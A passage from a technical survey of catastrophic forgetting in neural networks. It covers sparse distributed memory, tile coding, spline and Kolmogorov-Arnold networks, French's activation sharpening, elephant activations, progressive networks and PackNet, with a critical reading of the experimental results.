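Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, which French also described, applies the idea to strings of 1,000 bits. It covers the $2^{1000}$ possible strings with only a million locations, each of which has an address and 1,000 counters. To store a string, the memory finds every location whose address differs from the string in at most 450 bits. Two random addresses differ in about 500 bits, with a standard deviation of about 16, so only about 1,000 locations are this close. At each of them, the memory adds 1 to every counter where the string has a 1 and subtracts 1 where it has a 0. To recall the string, it adds up the counters over the same locations and outputs a 1 wherever the total is positive.

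Similar addresses select many of the same locations, so a slightly wrong address still retrieves the right string. Two random addresses, each selecting a thousandth of the locations, share only about one. A stored string contributes 1,000 to each of its own totals, while the other strings add random noise. By a simple estimate, this noise is typically about 140 after 10,000 random strings, which is harmless, and about 450 after 100,000, which is enough to get more than 1% of the bits wrong. French put the onset of saturation at slightly under 100,000 strings, after which old strings fade and the memory cannot store new ones either. This is a shortage of capacity rather than catastrophic forgetting. The estimate assumes random strings, and similar strings share more locations, so they interfere sooner.

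### Tile coding in front of a neural network

A neural network can combine tiles in ways that a weighted sum cannot. A hidden unit that receives all the tiles can respond only when a specific position tile and a specific velocity tile are both on. Ghiassian, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Two Geometric Input Transformation Methods for Fast Online Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using Mountain Car, a simulation in which an underpowered car has to get out of a valley. The network's inputs are the car's position and velocity. At each step the car can accelerate forwards, accelerate backwards or coast, and it loses one point per step until it reaches the top.

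In one version of the task, the system learned to predict the score of a fixed driving rule that always accelerates in the direction the car is already moving. The weighted sum was less accurate with separate tiles than with joint ones, but the neural network did equally well with both. With about 400 weights each, a network given raw inputs learned slowly but eventually became accurate, while a network given tile-coded inputs was fast and accurate. A weighted sum of joint tiles was fast but less accurate. When the system had to learn to drive, networks with 800 hidden units and raw inputs failed to learn in most runs, while the tile-coded networks succeeded.

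Separate tiling also made a much larger input manageable. A wandering robot learned to predict collisions from 50 colour pixels, which gave 150 numbers. Tiling each number separately produced 9,600 features, whereas joint tiling with four tiles per number would need $4^{150}$ tiles per grid. The tile-coded network worked well, but so did the weighted sum and the network on raw inputs. The robot test therefore shows that separate tiling is computationally feasible with an input of that size, but not that it reduces forgetting in this task.

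Ghiassian, Yu and colleagues traced the benefit to the shape of the region in which a ReLU unit is active, which is everything on one side of a straight boundary. On raw inputs that region can be half of the space, so training in one part of the space changes the unit's response far away. Tile coding turns each input into a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and a flat boundary can separate any one corner from all the others, so a unit can respond to a single small region. A flat boundary can similarly separate a small patch of a sphere from the rest. The team projected the inputs onto a sphere by adding one coordinate, and this worked about as well as tile coding. Feeding the network 50 or 100 local bumps, much like ALCOVE's units, did not work, even with the small values set to zero, so a sparse, local input code is not enough by itself. The explanation is incomplete because the units still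 tended to respond to broad regions after training on the sphere.

Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues then tested tile coding and a simpler method, binning, as ways to preprocess the inputs of five kinds of learner. Binning divides each coordinate into ranges and marks the one that contains the value, like a single tiling of that coordinate alone. The simplest learner was a network trained by plain gradient descent. Three others added replay of past experience, Adam (a method that adapts the step size for each weight), or both. The fifth added replay, Adam and a target network, which is an occasionally updated copy of the network that supplies the training targets. The tasks were both versions of Mountain Car, and Acrobot, in which a jointed figure hanging from a bar has to swing its feet above the bar. Acrobot's four inputs are two angles and two speeds of rotation.

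| | Mountain Car | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 2 | 4 |
| Binning | 20 bins per input, 40 features | 32 bins per input, 128 features |
| Tile coding | 8 grids of 4 × 4 tiles, 128 features | 8 grids of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 tiles, hashed to 512 features |
| Hidden units | 50 | 100 |

They ran every setting 30 times and compared each method at its best settings. Neither code made performance worse, and in most cases the networks learned faster and finished as well or better. All 30 comparisons between coded and raw inputs were statistically significant at the 5% level. Both codes also made the results less sensitive to the step size, which is useful because a good step size is hard to find in advance.

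Interference is a problem here even within one task, because the agent encounters different situations as its behaviour changes with learning. To measure interference, the team computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of the network's predictions at two states, which is the tangent kernel adjusted for the lengths of the gradients. They averaged this over all pairs from 500 sampled states. Both codes lowered the average for almost every learner and network size. The average generally fell as networks grew wider and hardly changed with depth.

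The measure captures overlap more than harm, since overlap helps when the errors at both states have the same direction. Positive and negative values can also cancel in the average. The team could apply the measure only to the prediction task, so the link between lower interference and better driving is plausible but unproven. Both tasks have few inputs, and Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues left open how well the method works with many inputs.

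### Splines

A weighted sum of tiles jumps at every tile boundary. Cubic B-splines, the smooth bumps that van Deventer and colleagues used, avoid this. At most four of them are nonzero at any point, however many there are in total. For a function of one variable, two inputs further apart than the width of a bump share none, so training on one leaves the output at the other unchanged. The simplest B-splines are flat blocks, which give a lookup table.

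When the input has several coordinates, the problem of separate tiles returns. The paper's additive model learns one spline function per coordinate and sums them, so two inputs are certain not to interfere only if they are far apart on every coordinate. In two dimensions, training in one small square also changes the output in a cross-shaped region around it, because points directly above, below or beside the square share a coordinate with points inside it.

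Van Deventer and colleagues used a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that any continuous function can be built from sums of one-variable functions and further one-variable functions of those sums. The second stage, which takes the sums as its input, loses the protection against forgetting because distant inputs can have the same sum. For example, if the first stage adds the coordinates, the inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9) both give 1. They reach the same bumps in the second stage, so training on one changes the output for the other.

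In the experiments, the models first learned a function on the unit square. They then trained for 20 epochs only on the central square, from 0.45 to 0.55 along each axis, where the target was now zero. Since that square covers 1% of the area, a model with perfect memory would keep almost the same average error. The table gives the error before and after this second task, averaged over 30 trials, for one target that is a sum of one-variable functions and another that involves a product.

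| Model | Sum: before | Sum: after | Product: before | Product: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive splines | 0.040 | 0.334 | 0.430 | 0.467 |
| Two-stage splines | 0.042 | 0.977 | 0.042 | 0.748 |
| Same two-stage structure, all weights random and trainable | 0.169 | 1.279 | 0.427 | 1.004 |
| Two-stage splines with pseudo-rehearsal | 0.042 | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.063 |

The additive model forgot least of the three that trained only on new data, but it could not learn the product. The two-stage spline model learned both functions, then forgot much of what it had learned. Pseudo-rehearsal almost eliminated forgetting without stored data, by mixing the new examples with random inputs whose targets are the model's own earlier outputs. A third target function gave the same ranking. In these two-dimensional tests, rehearsal therefore reduced forgetting much more than locality did.

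Locality is also a disadvantage when data are scarce. If the bumps are narrower than the gaps between training examples, the output in the gaps stays at its starting value. Van Deventer and colleagues call this stratification. It resembles the lookup table's failure to generalise to an empty cell.

### Do Kolmogorov-Arnold networks forget less?

*KAN* (2024) proposed a similar design for general use. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, each connection applies its own learned function instead of multiplying by a single weight:

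$$\phi(x) = w\,\sigma(x) + \sum_k c_k B_k(x)$$

Here the $B_k$ are B-splines, the $c_k$ are their weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed smooth function. The paper argued that KANs can avoid catastrophic forgetting because a training example changes only the few spline weights near it. In its test, the network learned a curve with several peaks, one peak at a time, without losing the earlier ones. The paper called the example extremely simple and warned that it was unclear what "locality" would mean with many inputs.

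Later tests mostly support that warning. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Still Catastrophically Forget but Differently from MLP*, Lee, Gomes and colleagues (2025) found that unmodified KANs often forget more than ordinary networks, although they can do better when combined with other methods against forgetting. They report that KANs did not avoid forgetting on more complex data sets in which different tasks share features.

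Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, used arithmetic tasks like McCloskey and Cohen's. They trained a KAN to add 1 to each digit, then 2, and so on up to 5. The KAN forgot almost nothing when it added binary numbers one bit at a time. But its errors on the later tasks had already fallen sharply while it trained on the first, because all five tasks use the same rule for adding bits. The result shows successful transfer, and is little evidence of whether splines keep tasks apart.

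With decimal digits, the network did forget, but it forgot less with finer splines. At a grid size of 10, which sets the number of intervals per spline, learning the second task raised error on the first by 0.46. At a grid size of 20, the increase was 0.32. For a given grid size, forgetting was roughly proportional to the overlap between the regions in which two tasks activated the same connections.

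In their theory, a KAN forgets nothing if no connection is active for both tasks. Strictly, a standard KAN cannot satisfy this, because $\sigma$ is nonzero almost everywhere, so its weight $w$ affects the output for nearly every input. They also argue that forgetting grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, but their bound on the overlap grows with dimension only if $r$, the radius of the active region, is above 1. The bound is proportional to $r^{d_i+d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the dimensions of the two tasks. The experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, with few examples per task, image networks with KAN layers remembered more than ordinary ones, even though the ordinary ones also had a penalty on changing important weights. On the harder images of Tiny-ImageNet, the ordinary networks did better.

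Results for language models were mixed. Rahman, Wang and colleagues froze two versions of the model Llama 2 and trained add-on modules, called adapters, on five successive sets of facts. After the last set, KAN adapters were more accurate than standard ones on the earlier sets in 13 of 16 settings when the adapters were large, but in only 9 of 16 when they were small. The small KAN adapters had about nine times as many weights as the standard ones, and each set contained only two to five examples.

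A more modest use of KANs is to replace only the last layer of a network with one. *KAC* (2025) reports doing this in several continual-learning systems built on pre-trained image networks. On CIFAR-100 in ten steps, average accuracy rose from 84.80% to 85.74% for one system and fell from 83.78% to 83.71% for another.

*KAN-CL* (Cheon, 2026) went further and protected each spline weight according to how much earlier tasks had used it. The method puts a KAN on top of a convolutional image network and also penalises changes to that network's important weights. It reduced forgetting by 88% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on CIFAR-100 compared with a "head-only" KAN baseline, but these figures combine the effects of the splines and both kinds of protection. Cheon's measurement of the overlap between tasks in the tangent kernel is a better guide to the effect of the splines alone. This overlap was 6% to 18%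 lower for the KAN than for an ordinary top layer with the same number of weights.

That modest reduction is unsurprising, given how few splines each connection has. Cheon's KAN divides each input's range into five intervals. Eight splines cover them, and four are active at any value. Two values share no spline only if one lies in the first interval and the other in the last. If values were spread evenly, this would happen for 2 pairs in 25. The KAN receives 256 such inputs from the image network, so two images almost certainly share splines on most of them. Finer intervals would reduce the sharing, but the KAN would need more weights and generalise less.

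No choice of local functions can remove this difficulty entirely. *Analysis of catastrophic interference with application to spline neural architectures* (2024) shows that if training can change a model's output everywhere, the model can avoid distal interference only if its size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A counting argument makes the result plausible. Suppose points a tenth apart must not interfere. A grid with ten points per coordinate has 100 points in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. To avoid interference, the gradients at these points must all be perpendicular to one another. A model cannot have more perpendicular gradients than weights, so with ten inputs it needs at least ten billion weights.

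The thesis also proposes a spline network of manageable size that limits distal interference without eliminating it, and concludes that this weaker guarantee is not enough for continual learning. It conjectures that any model of practical size will also need changes to its training data or training algorithm.

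## Can a network learn to keep its representations apart?

The designer fixes the scheme for partitions, tiles and splines before training. A standard network learns its own hidden representations, and ordinary gradient descent does not push it to keep them apart. In the 1991 paper that discussed ALCOVE and Kanerva's memory, French proposed changing the training algorithm to encourage this separation.

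### Activation overlap

To measure the overlap between two hidden representations, French took the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaged these over all $n$ units:

$$\text{overlap}(h, h') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min(h_i, h'_i)$$

In French's example, one input produces the activations (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another produces (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2). The overlap is the average of the smaller value at each position. Those values are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, so the overlap is 0.3. French proposed that interference is directly proportional to this overlap. The codes (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have zero overlap, so the connections from the hidden layer to the output can store a separate answer for each.

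### Activation sharpening

French's method, activation sharpening, makes the most active hidden units slightly more active and all the others slightly less active. If $A$ is a unit's activation, $k$ the number of units to sharpen and $\alpha$ the sharpening factor, the new activation is

$$A + \alpha(1 - A) \;\text{ for the } k \text{ most active units}, \qquad A - \alpha A \;\text{ for the others}$$

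Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the algorithm sharpens one unit. The code (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5) becomes (0.68, 0.4, 0.32, 0.4), and a second code (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5) becomes (0.32, 0.4, 0.68, 0.4). Their overlap falls from 0.45 to 0.36. If nothing else changed the activations, ten such steps would reduce the overlap to about 0.05.

Activations last only as long as the current input, so the algorithm has to build the change into the weights. It does this with an extra backward pass on every training step:

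1. Feed the input forward to the hidden layer and record the activations.
2. Compute the sharpened activations.
3. Treat the difference between the two as an error, and backpropagate it to the weights between the input and the hidden layer.
4. Run an ordinary forward and backward pass through the whole network.

Sharp codes protect old learning because backpropagation changes a connection in proportion to the activation of the unit below it. A new item with two highly active units mostly changes the connections from those two, so it seriously damages only old items that rely on the same units. French advised combining a low learning rate with a relatively high sharpening factor (0.2 for each), so that a new code becomes sharp before it disrupts much. A standard network forgets an item just as quickly whether it has practised it 100 times or 1,000 times. French hoped sharpening would make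 networks sensitive to the extra practice, because it keeps changing the weights after the network has learned the item.

### How many units to sharpen

French tested the method on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. The network learned eleven associations and then one new one. French then picked one of the original eleven and counted the training cycles that the network needed to relearn it, stopping any run at 500. The averages over twenty runs were:

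| Units sharpened | Cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain training) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 58 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

Another copy of French's paper gives 53 cycles for two units, which doesn't change the pattern. Sharpening more than five units was significantly worse than plain training.

The experiment measured savings rather than recall. On the first test after learning the new association, the network "invariably did very badly", with an average error above 0.5, and French gives no separate figures for the sharpened versions. The experiment therefore shows that sharpening left more of the old item in the weights, but not that the network could still produce the right answer.

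Sharpening too few units leaves too few codes. With one of eight units on, there are only eight codes for eleven associations, so some associations must share a code. With two units on, there are 28. French suggested choosing the smallest $k$ for which the number of possible codes exceeds the number of inputs, and in this experiment that rule gives the best setting. Sharpening too many units brings the overlap back. Two random codes share an average of 0.5 active units when two of eight units are on, but 2 when four are on. When the number of inputs is unknown, French suggested sharpening roughly as many units as the logarithm of the size of the hidden layer.

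### What sharp codes lose

French expected sharpening to reduce the network's ability to generalise, because it forces the input through a bottleneck. French (1994), in *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations*, described two ways this happens.

The first limitation is a shortage of codes. A network with ten hidden units and one sharpened unit has only ten codes, so it will struggle to learn fifteen categories. Plain training doesn't have this limit because it can use graded activations across the same ten units.

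The second is a loss of variety in the output. For example, a network with three hidden units and five output units might have to learn three items, whose targets switch on the first, third and fifth output units respectively. If each item has its own hidden unit, training builds a large positive weight from that unit to the correct output unit and large negative weights to the others. The second and fourth output units then stay off whatever the input is. A standard network would respond to new inputs with more varied patterns across all five units, and could distinguish some inputs that the sharpened network cannot.

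French's *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* summarises a 1993 workshop at which the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky argued that sharpening need not harm generalisation. He said that sharpening produces more robust weights but leaves the shape of each unit's response unchanged, whereas narrowing the receptive fields of fixed units does impair generalisation. French replied in the 1994 paper that Lewandowsky's group had measured the overall level of output activation and not its pattern. The examples in his reply are tiny constructed networks, so they show that sharpening can harm generalisation but not how large the loss usually is.

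Sharpening did worse on a larger test. French trained a network with ten hidden units to predict the party of 50 members of the US Congress from their votes in 1984. He then invented ten "mavericks", who voted like one party on six key issues but belonged to the other. After training on the mavericks, the network had completely forgotten the original 50. Networks with very sparse codes took longer to relearn the original members than a network trained without sharpening, and sharpening four units only brought the relearning time back to that of the unsharpened network.

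The sharpened codes for Democrats and Republicans had a low average overlap, yet forgetting remained high. This happened because French's measure counts every unit that is silent for both inputs as a sign of separation. If two inputs have the identical code (1, 0, 0, …, 0) over ten units, their overlap is only 0.1. If both have all ten units at 0.3, it is 0.3. But interference in the output weights depends on the dot products, which are 1 and 0.9, so the sparse pair interferes slightly more despite having a third of the overlap. French himself explained the forgetting by noting that the parties overlapped on very few units, so when the weights of those units changed, few other active units could compensate. He concluded that the separation between competing codes predicts forgetting better than their overlap does.

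### Codes that are both spread out and separate

French's next two methods aimed for codes that use many units but still differ from one another. Prototype biasing, which French presented at the 1993 workshop, uses a second network to learn a typical hidden code, or prototype, for each target output. Training pulls each new item's code towards the prototype for its target. It also pushes the code away from the previous item's code, by an amount that depends on how different the two targets are.

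Context biasing, the method of the 1994 paper, does without the second network. The network only has to remember the target and the hidden code of the previous item. Let $\sigma$ be the fraction of positions in which the new target differs from the previous one, and let $\beta$ be a fixed coefficient, usually 0.2 or 0.5. Each hidden unit's activation $A$ then changes according to whether it was higher or lower than the same unit's previous activation, $A_{\text{prev}}$:

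$$A + \sigma\beta(1 - A) \;\text{ if } A \ge A_{\text{prev}}, \qquad (1 - \sigma\beta)A \;\text{ if } A < A_{\text{prev}}$$

The network stores the new code in the weights with the same extra backward pass that sharpening uses. Suppose the previous code was (0.3, 0.7), the new one is (0.5, 0.5), the targets are opposite and $\beta$ is 0.5. The new code then moves to (0.75, 0.25). If the targets are the same, $\sigma$ is zero and the code does not change.

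This is more selective than sharpening because it separates items with different answers but lets items with the same answer keep sharing units, since overlap between them tends to help.

On the voting records, context biasing cut relearning time by more than half compared with plain training. The hidden codes for both parties used the whole layer and were clearly different. The networks also learned the original 50 members somewhat faster. In a preliminary test, relearning times stayed about the same when all the Republicans came first and all the Democrats second. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one small data set with invented exceptions. The rule also compares each item only with the one just before it, so it has no direct way to separate a new item from something the network learned long ago.

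### Pretraining on related material

Separation can also emerge without any special rule. In 1993, Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington reported that interference nearly disappeared in networks with prior training on related items. According to French's workshop summary, Hetherington first trained the network on many items of the same type as those in the later sequence, then measured savings in the usual way. The earlier knowledge constrained how the network encoded new items, so their codes overlapped one another less than they would have in an untrained network.

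The effect depends on the material having regular structure, so that a large sample teaches the network regularities that later items mostly fit. Besides reducing overlap, this means the network starts with smaller errors on new items, so its weights need to change less. Items that break the regularities, like French's mavericks, would presumably benefit much less.

McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network started from random weights, so it may be unfair to compare it with people, who bring a lifetime of learning to every list of nonsense syllables. But pretraining protects later learning in modern networks less reliably than this suggests. *Transfer without Forgetting* (2022) followed a pre-trained image network, a ResNet-18, as it learned the classes of CIFAR-100 in sequence with rehearsal. The network drifted further from its pre-trained weights with every task, so only the first task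 benefited fully from them. It also quickly forgot the pretraining task.

*Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) also found that sequential training soon made the features less general, even when the later tasks came from almost the same distribution of images as the pretraining. The paper's hypothesis is that no single task in the sequence could have taught the network such general features, so none maintains them. Systems such as RanPAC avoid this loss by freezing the pre-trained network, but then later tasks can't improve the representation.

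### Units that are silent but still change

French's methods make hidden activations sparse or separate. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, argue that sparse activations are enough in a linear approximator but not in a nonlinear one. Consider a network with one hidden layer. Let $z_i$ be the weighted sum that enters hidden unit $i$, plus a constant, let $\sigma$ now stand for the activation function, and let $u_i$ be the weight from unit $i$ to the output. With the hidden units' constants included, the layer-by-layer formula for the tangent kernel becomes

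$$\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x') = \sum_i \sigma(z_i)\,\sigma(z'_i) \;+\; (x\cdot x' + 1)\sum_i u_i^2\,\sigma'(z_i)\,\sigma'(z'_i)$$

The first sum comes from the weights between the hidden layer and the output. It is the ordinary overlap between two codes, and with fixed features, such as Loxley's sparse code, it is the only term. The second sum comes from the weights into the hidden layer, which a fixed encoder does not train. It depends on $\sigma'$, the slope of the activation function at each unit. (Lan and colleagues' version takes the output weights outside the sum, which is not valid in general but does not affect the argument.)

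A sparse code makes the first sum small, but the second can remain large. Their example is tanh, which outputs zero when its input is zero and is steepest there. A tanh unit can therefore output zero for an input while training on that input still changes the unit's weights, and so its response to other inputs.

The argument is weaker for other common units. A ReLU unit with zero output also has zero slope, and the slope of a sigmoid unit, which outputs values between 0 and 1, is never larger than its output. If the codes share no active units, both sums are zero or close to it. In practice, though, ordinary training doesn't make these units' codes sparse enough.

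Lan and colleagues designed an activation function whose output and slope are both near zero for most inputs:

$$\text{Elephant}(z) = \frac{h}{1 + |z/a|^d}$$

Here $a$ sets the width of the bump, $h$ its height and $d$ the steepness of its sides. With $a = 0.2$, $h = 1$ and $d = 4$, the output is 1 when the input is 0, 0.5 when it is ±0.2 and 0.06 when it is ±0.4. The function's name refers to the saying that an elephant never forgets. An elephant unit responds only to a strip between two parallel boundaries, while a ReLU unit responds to everything on one side of a boundary.

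They prove that as $d$ grows without limit, two inputs stop interfering if their weighted sums differ by more than $2a$ at every hidden unit. This condition is hard to meet because each strip is infinite in every direction but one, so two distant inputs can easily fall into the same strip for a few units. A network with 1,000 units will rarely satisfy it exactly, though the kernel should still be small if the sums differ by that much at most of the units.

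In the simplest test, a network with 1,000 hidden units was trained on 200 points from a sine curve, shown once each from left to right. The mean squared error was between 0.45 and 0.47 with four standard activation functions, and 0.41 with a method that encourages sparse codes. Always outputting zero would give an error of 0.5, so these networks retained almost nothing of the curve. With elephant units, the error was 0.008.

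The gains on images were smaller. The next table compares fully connected networks with 10,000 hidden units. They learned two classes at a time in a single pass, without stored examples or any signal that the task had changed.

| Accuracy on all ten classes | ReLU units | Elephant units |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 62.1% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 17.3% | 23.9% |
| CIFAR-10, using features from a frozen pre-trained network | 69.7% | 75.5% |

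Both kinds of network learned little that lasted on raw photographs, since guessing would score 10%. The fly-inspired algorithm reached 91% on the digits, but it requires information about when one task ends and the next begins. Elephant units did not help a more advanced image network, a ConvMixer trained from scratch, and its accuracy stayed near chance.

Lan and colleagues focused on forgetting within a single reinforcement-learning task. A deep Q-network learns to predict the long-term reward of each action and rehearses past experiences stored in a buffer. On four small tasks, they shrank the buffer from 10,000 experiences to as few as 32. Performance stayed high with elephant units and dropped significantly with the five other activation functions.

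They also compared the six functions on ten Atari games with a buffer of a million experiences, changing only the second-to-last layer. Elephant units had the best average score in six games. In Rainbow, an improved version of the deep Q-network, elephant units were best in five games and scored below ReLU in the other five, by a negligible margin in one. They had no clear advantage in soft actor-critic, a method that trains the agent's behaviour directly alongside its predictions. The best width was about 0.1 in one Atari game and 1.2 in another, and there is no principled way yet to choose it in advance.

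### Sparse codes with no backpropagation into them

Another way to remove the second sum in the kernel is to stop training the weights that produce the code. *The Art of Not Forgetting* (Atmuri and Bhogarajula, 2026) does this in CMP, a language model that reads text one byte at a time and predicts the next byte. Each byte value has two fixed random vectors of 1,024 numbers, one for when it comes first in a pair and one for when it comes second. To encode the latest pair of bytes, CMP multiplies the first byte's vector by the second's, position by position, then keeps the 64 largest results and sets the rest to zero. Two unrelated codes would share about four of their 64 active positions.

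CMP stores codes in a small memory, and changes a memory slot only when a new code resembles its contents closely enough. It predicts with a weighted sum of the current code, the codes retrieved from memory and a few other summaries of the text. Prediction errors change only the weights in this sum, by the simple rule for weighted sums. After each text, CMP measures how much each table of weights has changed, and slows later changes to the tables that have changed most.

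Atmuri and Bhogarajula trained CMP on 15 kinds of text in sequence, including Wikipedia, program code, Shakespeare and Hindi, without rehearsal or task labels. They compared it with a Transformer, the standard design for language models, of the same size (about 6.5 million weights), with and without a penalty on changing weights that mattered for earlier texts. They measured forgetting as the average rise in prediction error on the earlier texts by the end of training, in bits per byte.

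| Model | Forgetting (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Transformer, plain training | 2.79 |
| Transformer with penalty on changing important weights | 2.25 |
| CMP | 0.15 |

The difference is large, but part of it is probably because CMP learned little and so had less to forget. Its error on a single text was about 3.1 to 3.3 bits per byte, substantially higher than a comparable Transformer's. In an earlier set of three runs with less data, CMP beat a simple table of byte-pair frequencies by only 0.41 to 1.22 bits, and its average forgetting was 0.24 bits, a sizeable share of that gain. Atmuri and Bhogarajula repeated the CMP runs with different random seeds, but not the comparison with the Transformers.

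Forgetting also depended on the order of the texts. In a test on five of them, it was 0.44 in reverse order and 0.33 in a shuffled order. The paper gives 0.2353 for the original order, but it gives the same figure for one of the runs on all 15 texts, so the number may not come from the five-text test.

The text experiments do not separate the effect of the sparse codes from that of the fixed encoder or the slowed weight changes. The only direct comparison of sparse and dense codes used handwritten digits and showed no difference. But neither version forgot anything, so the comparison could not show whether sparse codes protect against forgetting. The 15 texts are the paper's own selection, and the code is not public.

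Atmuri and Bhogarajula also tried to make CMP more accurate by replacing its single encoding step with four stacked ones, but the error rose from 3.27 to 3.48 bits per byte. The stacked design had predicted single texts well on its own. They suspect that the stacked steps produced dense codes, which the memory could not handle well, but they did not test this.

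## How can the units and weights of one deep network be allotted to tasks?

French's sharpening and Lan and colleagues' elephant units push a network towards separate representations, but neither guarantees separation. A trainer can guarantee it by recording which weights or units each task relies on and preventing later training from changing them.

### Separate writing and separate reading

In Loxley's partitions, a task neither uses nor changes the weights of another. But forgetting occurs only when training on a later task changes weights that affect an earlier task's output. Later tasks can therefore use old weights as long as training leaves them unchanged, and most methods for deep networks allow this.

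In the three-feature example, suppose the trainer freezes the weights $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ after task A and gives task B three new weights on the same features. The output for $a$ uses only the frozen weights, and the output for $b$ adds the contributions of both sets. Task B therefore still starts with an output of 0.5, as it did with shared features, which helps if its target is 1 and hinders if it is −1. The output for $a$ now stays at 1 in both cases.

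Later tasks can benefit from earlier ones, but not the reverse, because the weights for earlier tasks are frozen. Training on task B cannot improve the answers on task A, even if the examples for task B contain information that would help.

### A new column for each task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave each task a whole new network, which they called a column. If $h_{k,i}$ is the list of activations in layer $i$ of column $k$, then

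$$h_{k,i} = f\Big(W_{k,i}\,h_{k,i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\,h_{j,i-1}\Big)$$

Here $W$ holds the column's own weights, $U$ holds the weights of lateral connections that bring in activations from earlier columns, and $f$ is the ReLU function. All earlier columns are frozen, so training on task $k$ changes only the $W$ and $U$ of column $k$. No connection runs from a new column to an old one, so the old columns keep producing exactly the same outputs. If the old features don't help with the new task, training can set the lateral weights near zero.

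The network grows quickly. In each layer above the first, the second column has two weight matrices and the tenth has ten, so ten tasks require 55 matrices, while an ordinary network has one. Rusu and colleagues slowed this growth with adapters, small layers that compress the activations of all earlier columns before passing them on. With adapters, each column has about as many lateral weights as the first column has weights.

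They tested the method with reinforcement learning on altered versions of Pong, other Atari games and 3D mazes. Since old columns cannot forget, the experiments measured transfer. The transfer score is an agent's average score over all of its training on a new game, as a percentage of the score of a single network trained only on that game. The table gives the mean over pairs of games, with the median in brackets.

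| Network | Pong variants | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, pre-trained on another game, all weights retrained | 181 (160) | 133 (110) | 235 (112) |
| Two columns, the first frozen at random weights | 134 (131) | 96 (95) | 185 (108) |
| Two columns, the first trained on another game | 209 (169) | 132 (112) | 491 (115) |

Progressive networks transferred about as well as ordinary retraining, which destroys the old skill. The large mean for the mazes comes from a few pairs of games, since the median is only 115. Part of the gain on Pong and the mazes did not depend on earlier learning, because a column of frozen random weights also raised scores there, though not on the Atari games. Every figure averages the best three of 25 runs with different settings, so typical runs probably did worse.

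When Rusu and colleagues went from Pong to a horizontally flipped Pong, the new column reused the old one's early visual layers and largely relearned the fully connected layer above them. This fits the evidence from image networks that tasks can often share early layers. They also found that each new column used only a fraction of its capacity, and that this fraction shrank as columns were added, so a full column per task is evidently wasteful.

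### PackNet

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, avoided the growth by finding room inside a network of fixed size. Large networks contain many weights that they hardly need, and deleting these weights, which is called pruning, costs little accuracy if some retraining follows. PackNet gives the pruned weights to the next task:

1. Train the network on the task, changing only the free weights. The task reads the frozen weights of all earlier tasks.
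2. In each layer, take the weights that this task has just trained and set the smallest 50% or 75% of them to zero.
3. Retrain the survivors for a few epochs to recover the lost accuracy.
4. Freeze the survivors for good. The zeroed weights are free for the next task.

At test time, a mask for the chosen task switches off every weight that later tasks added, which restores the network exactly as it was when that task finished training. The masks take little memory because every task uses all the weights frozen before it, so the system needs to store only which task first used each weight. With four tasks, this takes two bits per weight, in addition to the usual 32 for the weight itself.

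If each task prunes a fraction $p$ of the weights it could write to, task $k$ keeps a share $(1-p)\,p^{k-1}$ of the whole network and reads a share $1 - p^k$.

| Task | Share it keeps if $p = 0.5$ | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |

Training on the fifth task changes about 3% of the weights, but the network uses nearly all of them to perform it, so performance depends mostly on whether the features learned for earlier tasks are useful for the fifth. A trainer who knows the number of tasks in advance can divide the weights equally among them. With five tasks, the first would keep a fifth of the weights, the second a quarter of those left, the third a third of those left, the fourth half of those left, and the fifth all the rest.

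Mallya and Lazebnik started from VGG-16, an image network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and added three tasks in every possible order. The tasks were telling apart 200 kinds of bird, 196 models of car and 102 kinds of flower. The table gives the error rates after pruning 75% at each step. The third column of figures is for *Learning without Forgetting*, a method that trains all the weights on the new task while penalising changes in the network's outputs for the old tasks.

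| Task | New output layer only | PackNet | Learning without Forgetting | Separate network per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 30.9% | 39.2% | 28.4% |
| Birds | 36.8% | 25.0% | 30.4% | 22.6% |
| Cars | 56.4% | 15.8% | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Flowers | 20.5% | 9.8% | 15.2% | 8.7% |

PackNet's accuracy was within about 2.5 percentage points of that of four separate networks, at roughly a quarter of their combined size (595 MB against 2,173 MB). Its ImageNet accuracy fell 2.4 points after the first pruning and did not fall again.

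Later tasks lose accuracy instead of earlier ones. Mallya and Lazebnik pruned 50% of VGG-16's roughly 134 million weights after ImageNet, then 75% of the newly trained weights after each later task. This left 16.75 million weights for the first added task and about 13 million for the second. The error on cars was 16.0% when cars were the first added task, 18.3% when they were second and 19.9% when they were third. Mallya and Lazebnik suggest adding the hardest or least related task first, but a system that learns tasks as they arrive cannot choose their order.

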